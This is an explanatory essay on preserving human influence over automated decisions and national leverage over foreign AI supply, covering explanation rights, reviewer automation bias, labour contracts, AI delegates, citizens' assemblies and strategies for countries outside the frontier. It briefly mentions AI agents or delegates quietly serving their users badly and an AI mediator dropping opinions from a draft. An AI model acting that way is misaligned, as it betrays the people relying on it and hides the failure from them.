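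The GDPR also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. An Austrian woman used it after a phone company refused her a contract of about €10 a month because of her credit rating. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. Such an explanation might have exposed Robodebt quickly, since anyone with irregular pay could see the error in dividing annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly earnings.

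The EU's AI Act adds protections for uses it classifies as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 86 entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, even when a human made the final decision. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, and Article 26 requires employers to tell workers before using high-risk AI on them.

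The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main duties for high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for these uses. Under that timetable, people would have a right to an explanation before the law required systems to be built so that they could be explained. The Commission also proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR that would make it easier to automate decisions needed for a contract. Britain has already loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most fully automated decisions as long as people can challenge them and get a human to intervene.

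### Why reviewers approve what the machine proposes

In a German experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

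Reviewers don't reliably catch discrimination either. The Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

People may defer to advice whatever its source. In experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants followed an algorithm no more readily than they followed a human expert. But an office may use one algorithm for every case, so its mistakes can affect far more people than one expert's would.

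Heavy workloads make officials more likely to approve an AI system's recommendations without examining them. In a hypothetical example, an official must clear 60 cases a day, and the system is right in 57 of them. Examining each case properly takes 20 minutes, so examining all 60 would take 20 hours. If she approves every recommendation, she finishes on time and is right 95 percent of the time. She may also expect more blame for a mistake made by overruling the system than for one made by following it.

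An office can make its reviewers less likely to accept an AI system's mistakes. It can have them record their own judgment before they see the system's, give them time and authority to disagree, and slip in cases with known errors to test them. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that making people think before seeing AI advice reduced their overreliance on it more than explanations did, although people liked this approach less. Publishing how often reviewers overrule the system would help outsiders notice when reviewers approve everything without real scrutiny, though a low rate could also mean that the system is good.

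These measures all cost money, which gives institutions a reason to weaken them. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues expect mandatory human oversight to be mostly a stopgap. As systems become more complex, reviewers may also need another AI to understand the decisions they are reviewing.

### Reaching a person, and finding out about the machine

A right to human review does little for people who can't reach the office. France's highest administrative court ruled in 2022 that the government could require online applications for residence permits only if it helped people who struggled with the online system and offered another route to those who still couldn't apply. In December 2024 the country's Defender of Rights, an official watchdog, reported that problems with the system were still violating applicants' rights on a large scale. Even after the ruling, applicants still needed a working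 counter or phone line, much like households in Jharkhand whose fingerprints wouldn't scan.

Other rules cover people who could use AI but prefer not to. In 2023, 94 percent of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to digital integrity, which includes a right to an offline life. Spain passed a law in December 2025 that lets customers of large companies ask for a human instead of a bot, and gave the companies a year to comply. Since June 2026, EU rules have let people buying financial services online ask for a person if the seller uses a chatbot. There is little evidence yet on how well these newer rights work. A company could comply by assigning one employee and making customers wait two hours, so a limit on waiting times matters as much as the right itself.

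Public registers can reveal that an automated system exists, which people need to know before they can challenge it. The Netherlands has a national register of government algorithms. Britain made its register mandatory for central departments in February 2024. The Guardian found in November that none had registered an AI system since the requirement began, though the government has published many more entries since that report. The AI Act will require public authorities to register many high-risk uses in an EU database, but the public will not be able to see entries on policing and migration.

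Most benefit claimants will never read a register, so its main users are likely to be journalists, lawyers and campaigners. A register would have helped against Robodebt only if it had included the debt calculation and the legal advice, because the scheme itself was never a secret.

### What workers won while they could stop production

Workers have obtained some of the most specific limits on AI through contracts. After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood's film and television writers reached an agreement that bars studios from treating AI as a writer or using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit. Studios must tell writers when material they give them was generated by AI. They cannot require writers to use AI, but writers may choose to use it if the studio agrees.

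Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024. They settled the dispute over automation the following January, a week before they could strike again. The contract they ratified in February 2025 runs until 2030 and bars new equipment that works without human involvement. Employers may introduce semi-automated cranes, but must provide jobs alongside them.

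German employers with a works council, which employees elect to represent them, legally need its agreement to introduce technology that can monitor workers' behavior or performance. Works councils cannot call strikes, and if the two sides disagree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess AI has been entitled to an outside expert at the employer's expense.

| Group | Source of its power | Main protection | Main gap |
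|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | Stopping new scripts | Nobody can make them use AI, and AI gets no writing credit | No agreed ban on training AI with their scripts |
| US dockworkers, 2025 | Closing ports | No new fully automated equipment | Allows semi-automated equipment |
| German works councils | A legal right to withhold agreement | A say over systems that can monitor staff | No veto over job cuts |

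The dockworkers' terms protect their leverage as well as their jobs. As long as a port needs people to run its cranes, a strike can close it, and the union can defend the same terms in 2030. The writers' terms protect their leverage less, because a studio could comply with all of them and still order fewer scripts. Their contract also lasted only until May 2026, so they had to bargain over AI again within three years. Data-entry clerks would struggle to win either set of terms, because their employers could replace them during a strike.

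German works councils' right to a say over workplace technology looks more durable because it doesn't depend on how much a strike would cost the employer. But fewer than half of German private-sector employees have a works council, and the right doesn't cover every use of AI. In 2024, a Hamburg court ruled that a company didn't need its works council's agreement to let staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the company couldn't see what they did in those accounts.

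Workers can also refuse to build or run a system they object to. Thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against a contract to analyze drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire. In 2024, it fired around 50 employees after protests over a contract with Israel's government. Google may have responded differently because skilled engineers were harder to replace in 2018, but the 2024 protests were also more disruptive and included sit-ins at company offices. Agencies that still rely on staff could protect such refusals by law and give officials a confidential way to report an unlawful system.

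### A delegate for everyone

Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing "AI delegates", systems that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with other AI. A delegate could have asked Centrelink for the calculation behind a debt, found the flaw and drafted an appeal in minutes. It could also have found thousands of other people with the same problem, who had no way of knowing on their own that tribunals kept ruling against Centrelink.

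Whoever runs the delegate could turn it against its user. A company might steer people toward its partners, and Project Deal suggested that people may not notice when their agent serves them badly. Pattison and colleagues point to the law of agency, which requires human agents to be loyal and obedient to the people they represent and to act with care. They also want platforms to disclose when they block or slow down agents. Agents would have to identify themselves, but on websites that allow anonymous visitors they would only have to show that somebody had authorized them. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of a related bill, the AI AGENT Act, in June 2026.

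Governments could provide delegates as a public service, much as they fund legal aid, so that poor people wouldn't have to rely on the cheapest commercial agent. But the delegate would often be challenging the government that paid for it. Australia's welfare rights groups faced the same conflict over Robodebt. Separate funding, an independent board and a choice of several approved delegates would help. The government should have no access to what people tell their delegates.

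People who refuse AI would gain nothing from AI delegates and could end up worse off. If most appeals arrived in a format that software could process, an office might leave handwritten letters until last. A fair scheme would let people spend the same public money on a human adviser instead and give their cases equal priority. Some proposals go further and would have software predict each person's vote on an issue. Someone who had kept their data away from AI would then have no vote, or one based on a guess.

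### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly needs no AI. Organizers choose members by lottery, usually adjusted to reflect the population in age, sex and region. The members hear from experts, discuss a question over several weekends and make recommendations. An assembly could recommend which public decisions a government may automate, or how many wrongful refusals to accept in exchange for catching more fraud. Someone who has never used a chatbot is as likely to be invited as a programmer, although people with little free time are less likely to accept.

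The government usually picks the question for a citizens' assembly and decides what to do with the answer. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalizing abortion, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but he rejected some of the 149 it made and his government weakened others. Members later gave the government's response an average score of 3.3 out of 10. An assembly has more influence if a law requires a referendum or a parliamentary vote on its proposals.

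AI could allow far more people to take part. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator that turns a group's opinions into a shared statement. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterward. But an AI mediator can leave out opinions when drafting the statement. An assembly on automated benefits would need to choose its own mediator, keep the original comments public and let members reject the draft. Members who didn't want to type their views into an AI system could give them to a human note-taker.

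## What can countries without frontier AI do?

Most governments will probably get their best AI from abroad for years to come. High-income countries host 77 percent of the capacity in data centers that rent out space, and low-income countries host less than 0.1 percent, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). The influence of countries outside the AI frontier will therefore depend partly on the terms of supply. A citizens' assembly in Kenya, for example, could decide how the country's tax office uses AI, but it couldn't make a foreign company keep supplying the AI.

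### How dependence could cost a country influence

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. It believed the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that other public models could already do the same things.

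The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), and customers began to regain access the next day. The interruption was short, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Americans had also lost access, which may have helped end the restrictions quickly. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig suggests that companies consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If AI companies build such checks, a future order could cut off foreigners alone, and few American voters would notice.

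China may also restrict exports of its AI. On October 16, 2026, it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies and invited comments until November 15. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply when a company installs a model containing restricted technology abroad, but not when it offers the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. They could cover models with 2 trillion or more parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The draft doesn't name any models, but two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max, are already that large (Chan, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, 2026).

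If China adopts these rules, foreigners could still rent its largest models but might find it harder to get their own copies, which the developer couldn't later withdraw. The effect may be small, because technology already public would be exempt and the commerce ministry has promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, cites analysts who expect companies to keep exporting restricted technologies by following the rules.

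The United States has controlled exports of advanced chips since 2018, mainly to hold back China. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced a rule that would also have capped how many advanced AI chips most other countries could import, including Poland, Portugal and Switzerland but not Germany or France. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, days before companies had to comply. For four months, Polish plans for large data centers depended on decisions in Washington that Poles had no vote on.

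Countries can also lose influence without a government order. A ministry that has trained its staff and built its records around one provider may accept a price rise because switching would cost more. The provider's profits, and much of the tax on them, may go to another country. Setting rules for a foreign company is harder if it can afford to leave. In 2025, a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta for breaking consumer and privacy laws, and the World Bank reports that Meta then said it might withdraw from Nigeria. Leaving the European Union would cost Meta far more, so that threat would be less believable there.

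Suppliers may not even need to make threats. The World Bank draws a parallel with genetically modified crops, on which the EU was much more cautious than the United States. Countries with close ties to the EU tended to ratify an international agreement on the safety of genetically modified organisms early, while those closer to the United States ratified it later or never. Some of these countries may simply have agreed with their larger partner.

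A government generally won't make concessions worth more than it would lose if its AI were cut off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sudden cutoff would cost a country $1 billion because its banks, hospitals and tax office all use one foreign provider. The provider's government could demand concessions worth almost $1 billion, such as a military base or favorable votes at the UN. If the country kept a weaker model ready on its own computers, a cutoff might cost only $200 million, and the country could refuse any demand worth more than that.

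Suppose the backup costs $20 million a year and would reduce the damage from a cutoff by $800 million. If the chance of a cutoff is 1 percent a year, the backup prevents an average loss of $8 million a year, which is less than it costs. But it also takes $800 million off what another government could demand by threatening a cutoff, even if no cutoff ever happens. A finance ministry that counts only the expected damage from cutoffs will spend too little on backups.

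### Adopting cheap tools and adapting them

The World Bank recommends that developing countries first adopt existing AI tools, then adapt them to local needs, and only later try to advance the frontier. The first two steps have become much cheaper. The price of using a model about as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to 7 cents two years later.

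AI tutoring has improved learning in several countries, but evidence on other uses is limited. Only 0.2 percent of articles about AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of their care. Cheap AI tools could still be very useful where there are few doctors or agricultural advisers, since the alternative is often no advice.

Adopting a tool doesn't by itself give a country more leverage, and relying on one supplier for everything reduces it. Adapting tools helps more, because it trains people who can move a service to another model. For example, a team that has collected data on Kenyan soils and crop diseases can reuse that data with another model if its supplier raises prices. The World Bank recommends having several suppliers for each layer of AI, such as chips, cloud services and models, and making sure their products work together.

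Gaurav Nayyar, who directed the World Bank report, says "the window to get this right is narrow". One reason is that developers may stop giving models away. Among new models that researchers consider notable, the share anyone can download fell from 56 percent in 2020 to about 40 percent in 2025. Meta, once the best-known American company to release downloadable models, has moved toward keeping its new ones private.

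### Running open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, also called weights. Anyone with suitable computers can download it, modify it and run it without further permission from the developer. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. Groups in Switzerland, Singapore, Chile and the United Arab Emirates have also released open models, some focused on regional languages.

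Open-weight models are the most practical backup for most governments because a downloaded model keeps working even if its supplier turns hostile. They also help countries that never use them, because commercial providers competing with them have to keep prices down or offer something better.

Being some months behind the frontier matters little for translating a form or explaining a pension rule, but more for detecting fraud or defending computer networks, where criminals may be using the latest AI. Old models would also become less useful if developers stopped releasing new ones. Chinese models can also reflect the Chinese government's views. DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, but the American company Perplexity downloaded it in 2025 and retrained it to answer them. A government without skilled engineers might not notice subtler problems.

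A country also needs somewhere to run these models. If it rents computing power from a foreign cloud company, that company or its government can still cut off the country's access.

### Building national or shared computing power

The EU plans to build what it calls AI gigafactories. When the European Commission announced the idea in February 2025, it said each would have around 100,000 advanced AI chips. By November 2026, it planned seven of them for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). That is less than a twentieth of what the World Bank expects five American companies to spend in 2026.

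Europe would still import most of the chips for the gigafactories, so it wouldn't be self-sufficient. But chips keep working for years after delivery, so the EU would have time to respond to an export ban, whereas a cloud service can stop the same day. Europe could use the gigafactories to train its own models or to keep public services running on open-weight ones.

The World Bank warns poorer countries against pursuing "AI sovereignty", meaning national control over the computers, data and models they rely on. National projects are often too small to compete and still rely on imported hardware. They can use up money that a country needs for health and schools. Data centers can also provoke local opposition, as they have in Malaysia, Brazil and Mexico. A government that has promised national AI cannot respond by building abroad, as a company could.

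These are good reasons for a poor country not to build a smaller version of Silicon Valley. But the World Bank judges such projects mainly by whether they help development and make countries independent, and it accepts that they are "rational if the objective is reduced dependence". The backup in the invented example made threats much less effective, even though it didn't make the country independent or pay for itself as insurance. A modest public data center that can run essential services may therefore be worthwhile even if it never makes a profit. Several small countries could share one, though they would have to agree in advance who could use it in an emergency.

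### Bargaining with something scarce

A few countries outside the frontier make things that AI companies can't easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the world's computer memory. These countries could demand guaranteed access to AI in exchange for these products, but they also depend on the United States for trade and defense, and ASML's machines contain American parts. ASML's monopoly has so far served American policy more than it has helped the Netherlands bargain. Since 2019, under American pressure, the Netherlands has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China.

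China has used its minerals more forcefully. It produces 99 percent of the world's gallium, a metal used in some fast chips, and 69 percent of rare earths. After it tightened controls on rare earths in 2025, the United States agreed to suspend a rule that extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China suspended several of its own controls in return.

Poorer countries with minerals have had more trouble doing this because they seldom process what they mine. Guinea has the largest reserves of bauxite, the ore that gallium comes from, but in 2022 it sent over 80 percent of its bauxite exports to China. Raw materials can still bring some leverage, though that doesn't guarantee access to AI. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, stopped exporting it in February 2025, and the price more than doubled by the end of the year.

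Electricity and land may be more promising. A company can choose among many countries before it builds a data center, but it can't move the building afterward, so bargaining power shifts toward the host country. Economists call this the "obsolescing bargain". Companies anticipate it and ask for guarantees before they build. India has offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047. Governments that compete for data centers this way may give up their leverage before construction starts. They could instead ask for a reserved share of the computing power, which would be useful even if the company paid little tax.

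Data gives most poor countries less leverage than they might expect. Their records are often scattered across agencies and languages, and a developer may not value any single collection enough to make concessions for it.

### Acting together

Together, middle powers have a combination of customers, money, chip machinery and energy that none of them has alone. They could buy computing power jointly, promise to share it if a supplier cut one of them off, or all refuse contracts that let a company change the terms at will. They can also enforce their laws together, as Australia and Britain did when they jointly investigated the American facial recognition company Clearview AI.

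Keeping every country in a boycott is difficult. If five countries are all essential to a boycott and each has an independent 90 percent chance of holding out, the boycott has only a 59 percent chance of lasting. A large supplier can reduce that chance by offering one member a separate deal.

Many middle powers are joining an American-led group instead of forming their own. The United States launched the Pax Silica Initiative in 2025 to secure supply chains for AI. Fourteen countries, including Japan, South Korea, India and Norway, had signed its declaration by the time the World Bank published its report in August 2026. Membership may bring investment and better access, but most signatories rely on the United States for defense and trade much more than it relies on them.

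The table compares the strategies. The ratings of cost are rough judgments.

| Strategy | Cost | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt and adapt cheap tools | Low | Good results in some schools, little evidence in health care | Can increase dependence on one supplier |
| Run open-weight models | Moderate | Good models are already free to download | Developers may stop releasing new ones |
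| Build national or shared computing | High | The EU's gigafactories are still at the planning stage | Most chips come from abroad |
| Bargain with a scarce input | Low, unless others retaliate | China won concessions with rare earths | Few countries have something others can't replace |
| Act jointly | Low in money, high in compromise | Some success in other fields, such as medicines | Members can make separate deals |

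Most countries could afford to combine the first two strategies with a small amount of shared computing power. Perhaps a dozen countries could realistically bargain with a scarce input.

### How poorer countries got HIV medicines

In 2000, a year of combination therapy for HIV cost over $10,000. The treatment had made HIV manageable in rich countries, but hardly anyone in Africa could get it. A 1995 agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, required members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to grant 20-year patents on medicines, though poorer members had more time to comply. TRIPS also allowed compulsory licensing, in which a government lets someone else make or import a patented product without the owner's consent, usually in return for a royalty.

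Using these rights was risky. South Africa passed a law in 1997 that made it easier to obtain cheaper medicines, and around 40 drug companies sued. The US government put the country on a trade watch list.

In February 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered to sell a three-drug HIV treatment to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient per year. India did not yet grant patents on medicines themselves, so Cipla could legally make its own versions. In April, after protests in South Africa and abroad, the drug companies dropped their lawsuit. Anthrax attacks killed five people in the United States that autumn, and the American government threatened to override Bayer's patent on an antibiotic. After that, it was harder for American officials to object when African governments wanted to override patents on drugs for AIDS, which was killing far more people.

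WTO members met in Doha, Qatar, that November. African countries, Brazil, India and others had pressed for a declaration on medicines, and all members agreed to one. It stated that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" governments from protecting public health, and that each government could decide when to issue a compulsory license. The declaration mostly confirmed what the treaty already allowed, but it made countries harder to punish for using their rights.

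Malaysia, Zambia, Indonesia and others soon issued licenses for HIV medicines. In 2007, Brazil stopped paying Merck $1.59 per pill for one drug and imported an Indian version for about 45 cents. Threatening to issue a license was sometimes enough to get a discount. Ellen 't Hoen and colleagues later counted 176 cases between 2001 and 2016 in which governments used or considered using such exceptions to patent rules.

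Competition among Indian producers kept pushing prices down. By 2023, a year's supply of a newer, better drug combination cost less than $45. More than 30 million people worldwide now receive HIV treatment, compared with about 50,000 in sub-Saharan Africa in 2002. Donors, especially the Global Fund and the American program PEPFAR, deserve much of the credit, because even $350 a year was too much for most patients and many governments.

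Retaliation continued despite the declaration. After Thailand issued compulsory licenses in 2006 and 2007, the American company Abbott withdrew its applications to sell several new medicines there. Countries without drug factories also struggled to use compulsory licenses. The WTO created a procedure for them in 2003, but it has led to only one completed order, which a Canadian company delivered to Rwanda in 2008 and 2009.

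### Which of these conditions are missing for AI

Patents describe how an invention works, and a skilled chemist can analyze a pill. But AI companies keep the weights of their best models secret, so permission to copy a model would be useless on its own. A government could order a company to hand over the weights only if the company had them, or other valuable assets, in that government's territory.

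Chinese open-weight developers are the nearest equivalent to India's generic producers. But the Indian pills contained the same active ingredients as the originals, while the best open-weight models are weaker than the leading ones. The 2001 drug combination remained useful for years, whereas AI models become outdated quickly. A clinic can store pills and use them without further help, but a downloaded model needs chips and electricity every time someone uses it.

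Poor countries also had a legal basis for their demands for HIV drugs, because TRIPS already contained the exceptions they wanted to use. No treaty obliges a country to share its AI. Africa accounted for only about 1 percent of global drug sales, so companies lost little when prices fell there. Governments at the AI frontier, however, may see exports of their best models as a security risk, which would make them less willing to share. It would also be harder to build a mass movement around unequal access to AI than around millions of preventable deaths.

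Cipla's offer may be a better guide for AI than the declaration. Companies lowered their prices partly because customers could buy elsewhere. Countries outside the frontier could jointly fund public open-weight models, much as donors funded medicines, so they would have an alternative if Chinese companies stopped releasing their own models.

### Who has a say in international forums?

Every country has a place at the UN, which in 2025 set up a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI. The panel's 40 experts come from all five of the UN's regional groups, so rich countries don't control its findings. Its July 2026 report proposed a shared framework for developing AI responsibly, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026). The panel can only advise and the dialogue can't bind anyone, but countries outside the frontier can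 use both to find allies and draw attention to problems such as the June suspension.

On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Countries outside the frontier have a large majority in the General Assembly, which could help them shape such a framework. But the Assembly's resolutions on AI aren't legally binding, and the United States and China can each veto binding action in the Security Council.

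The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 9, 2026, has fewer members but includes companies. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to have outside testing done "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). An alert could help a small country protect its hospitals, but neither promise guarantees it access to AI. The signatories set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

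In September 2026, the two leading powers set up a direct dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, AsiaOne reports. Other countries may benefit if this prevents an accident, but they don't take part in it. Many countries were also absent from earlier initiatives. A UN advisory body looked at seven AI agreements and declarations from outside the UN system and found that seven rich countries had joined all of them and 118 countries had joined none.

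Countries may gain more influence for less effort by helping to write technical standards. Companies that want to sell in many countries often follow standards from the International Organization for Standardization. These standards could, for example, define how to test a system in languages with little digital text. Developing countries make up only a third of the members of the main committee on AI standards, so they could gain influence by sending more experts.

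| Forum | Power of countries outside the frontier | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue | Experts on the panel and a voice for every country | Advice only |
| Guterres's proposed framework | A large majority in the General Assembly | Needs the consent of the United States and China |
| Paris Call | A few can sign and receive alerts | No enforcement, and both leading powers are absent |
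| US–China dialogue | None | Closed to others |
| Standards committees | A chance to write technical rules | Few have enough experts to take part |

### Would limiting AI leave a country behind?

A country might prefer to slow AI down so that employers and officials keep needing its people. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist replacing people with AI may eventually lose out to those who don't. If one country keeps human clerks and its neighbor doesn't, the neighbor may attract more investment and afford a stronger army. Tokugawa Japan's long peace left it vulnerable in a similar way.

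How far a cautious country would fall behind economically depends on how much AI speeds up growth. Suppose two countries' economies start at the same size and the cautious country's grows by 2 percent a year. If the other grows by 3 percent, the cautious country's economy will be 18 percent smaller than the other after 20 years. Many voters might accept that in exchange for keeping their influence. If the other grows by 7 percent, the cautious country's economy will be 62 percent smaller, and the country may struggle to defend its choice.

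Limits on replacing workers with AI needn't cover the whole economy. A call center that has to use people may lose its foreign customers within a year, but a country that requires judges to write their own rulings won't lose cases to foreign courts as a result. Countries could therefore protect human work in courts, schools and care at a lower cost than in export industries. They could also agree on common limits, though an agreement without the United States and China would still leave its members at a disadvantage.

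Adopting AI quickly is also risky for countries outside the frontier, because most of the AI they adopt will be foreign. A tax office that replaces all its staff with an imported system saves on wages but has nobody to do the work if the supplier cuts off access. Keeping enough trained people to do the essential work for a few months would make a cutoff less damaging. It would also mean that the government still needs the work of some of its citizens.
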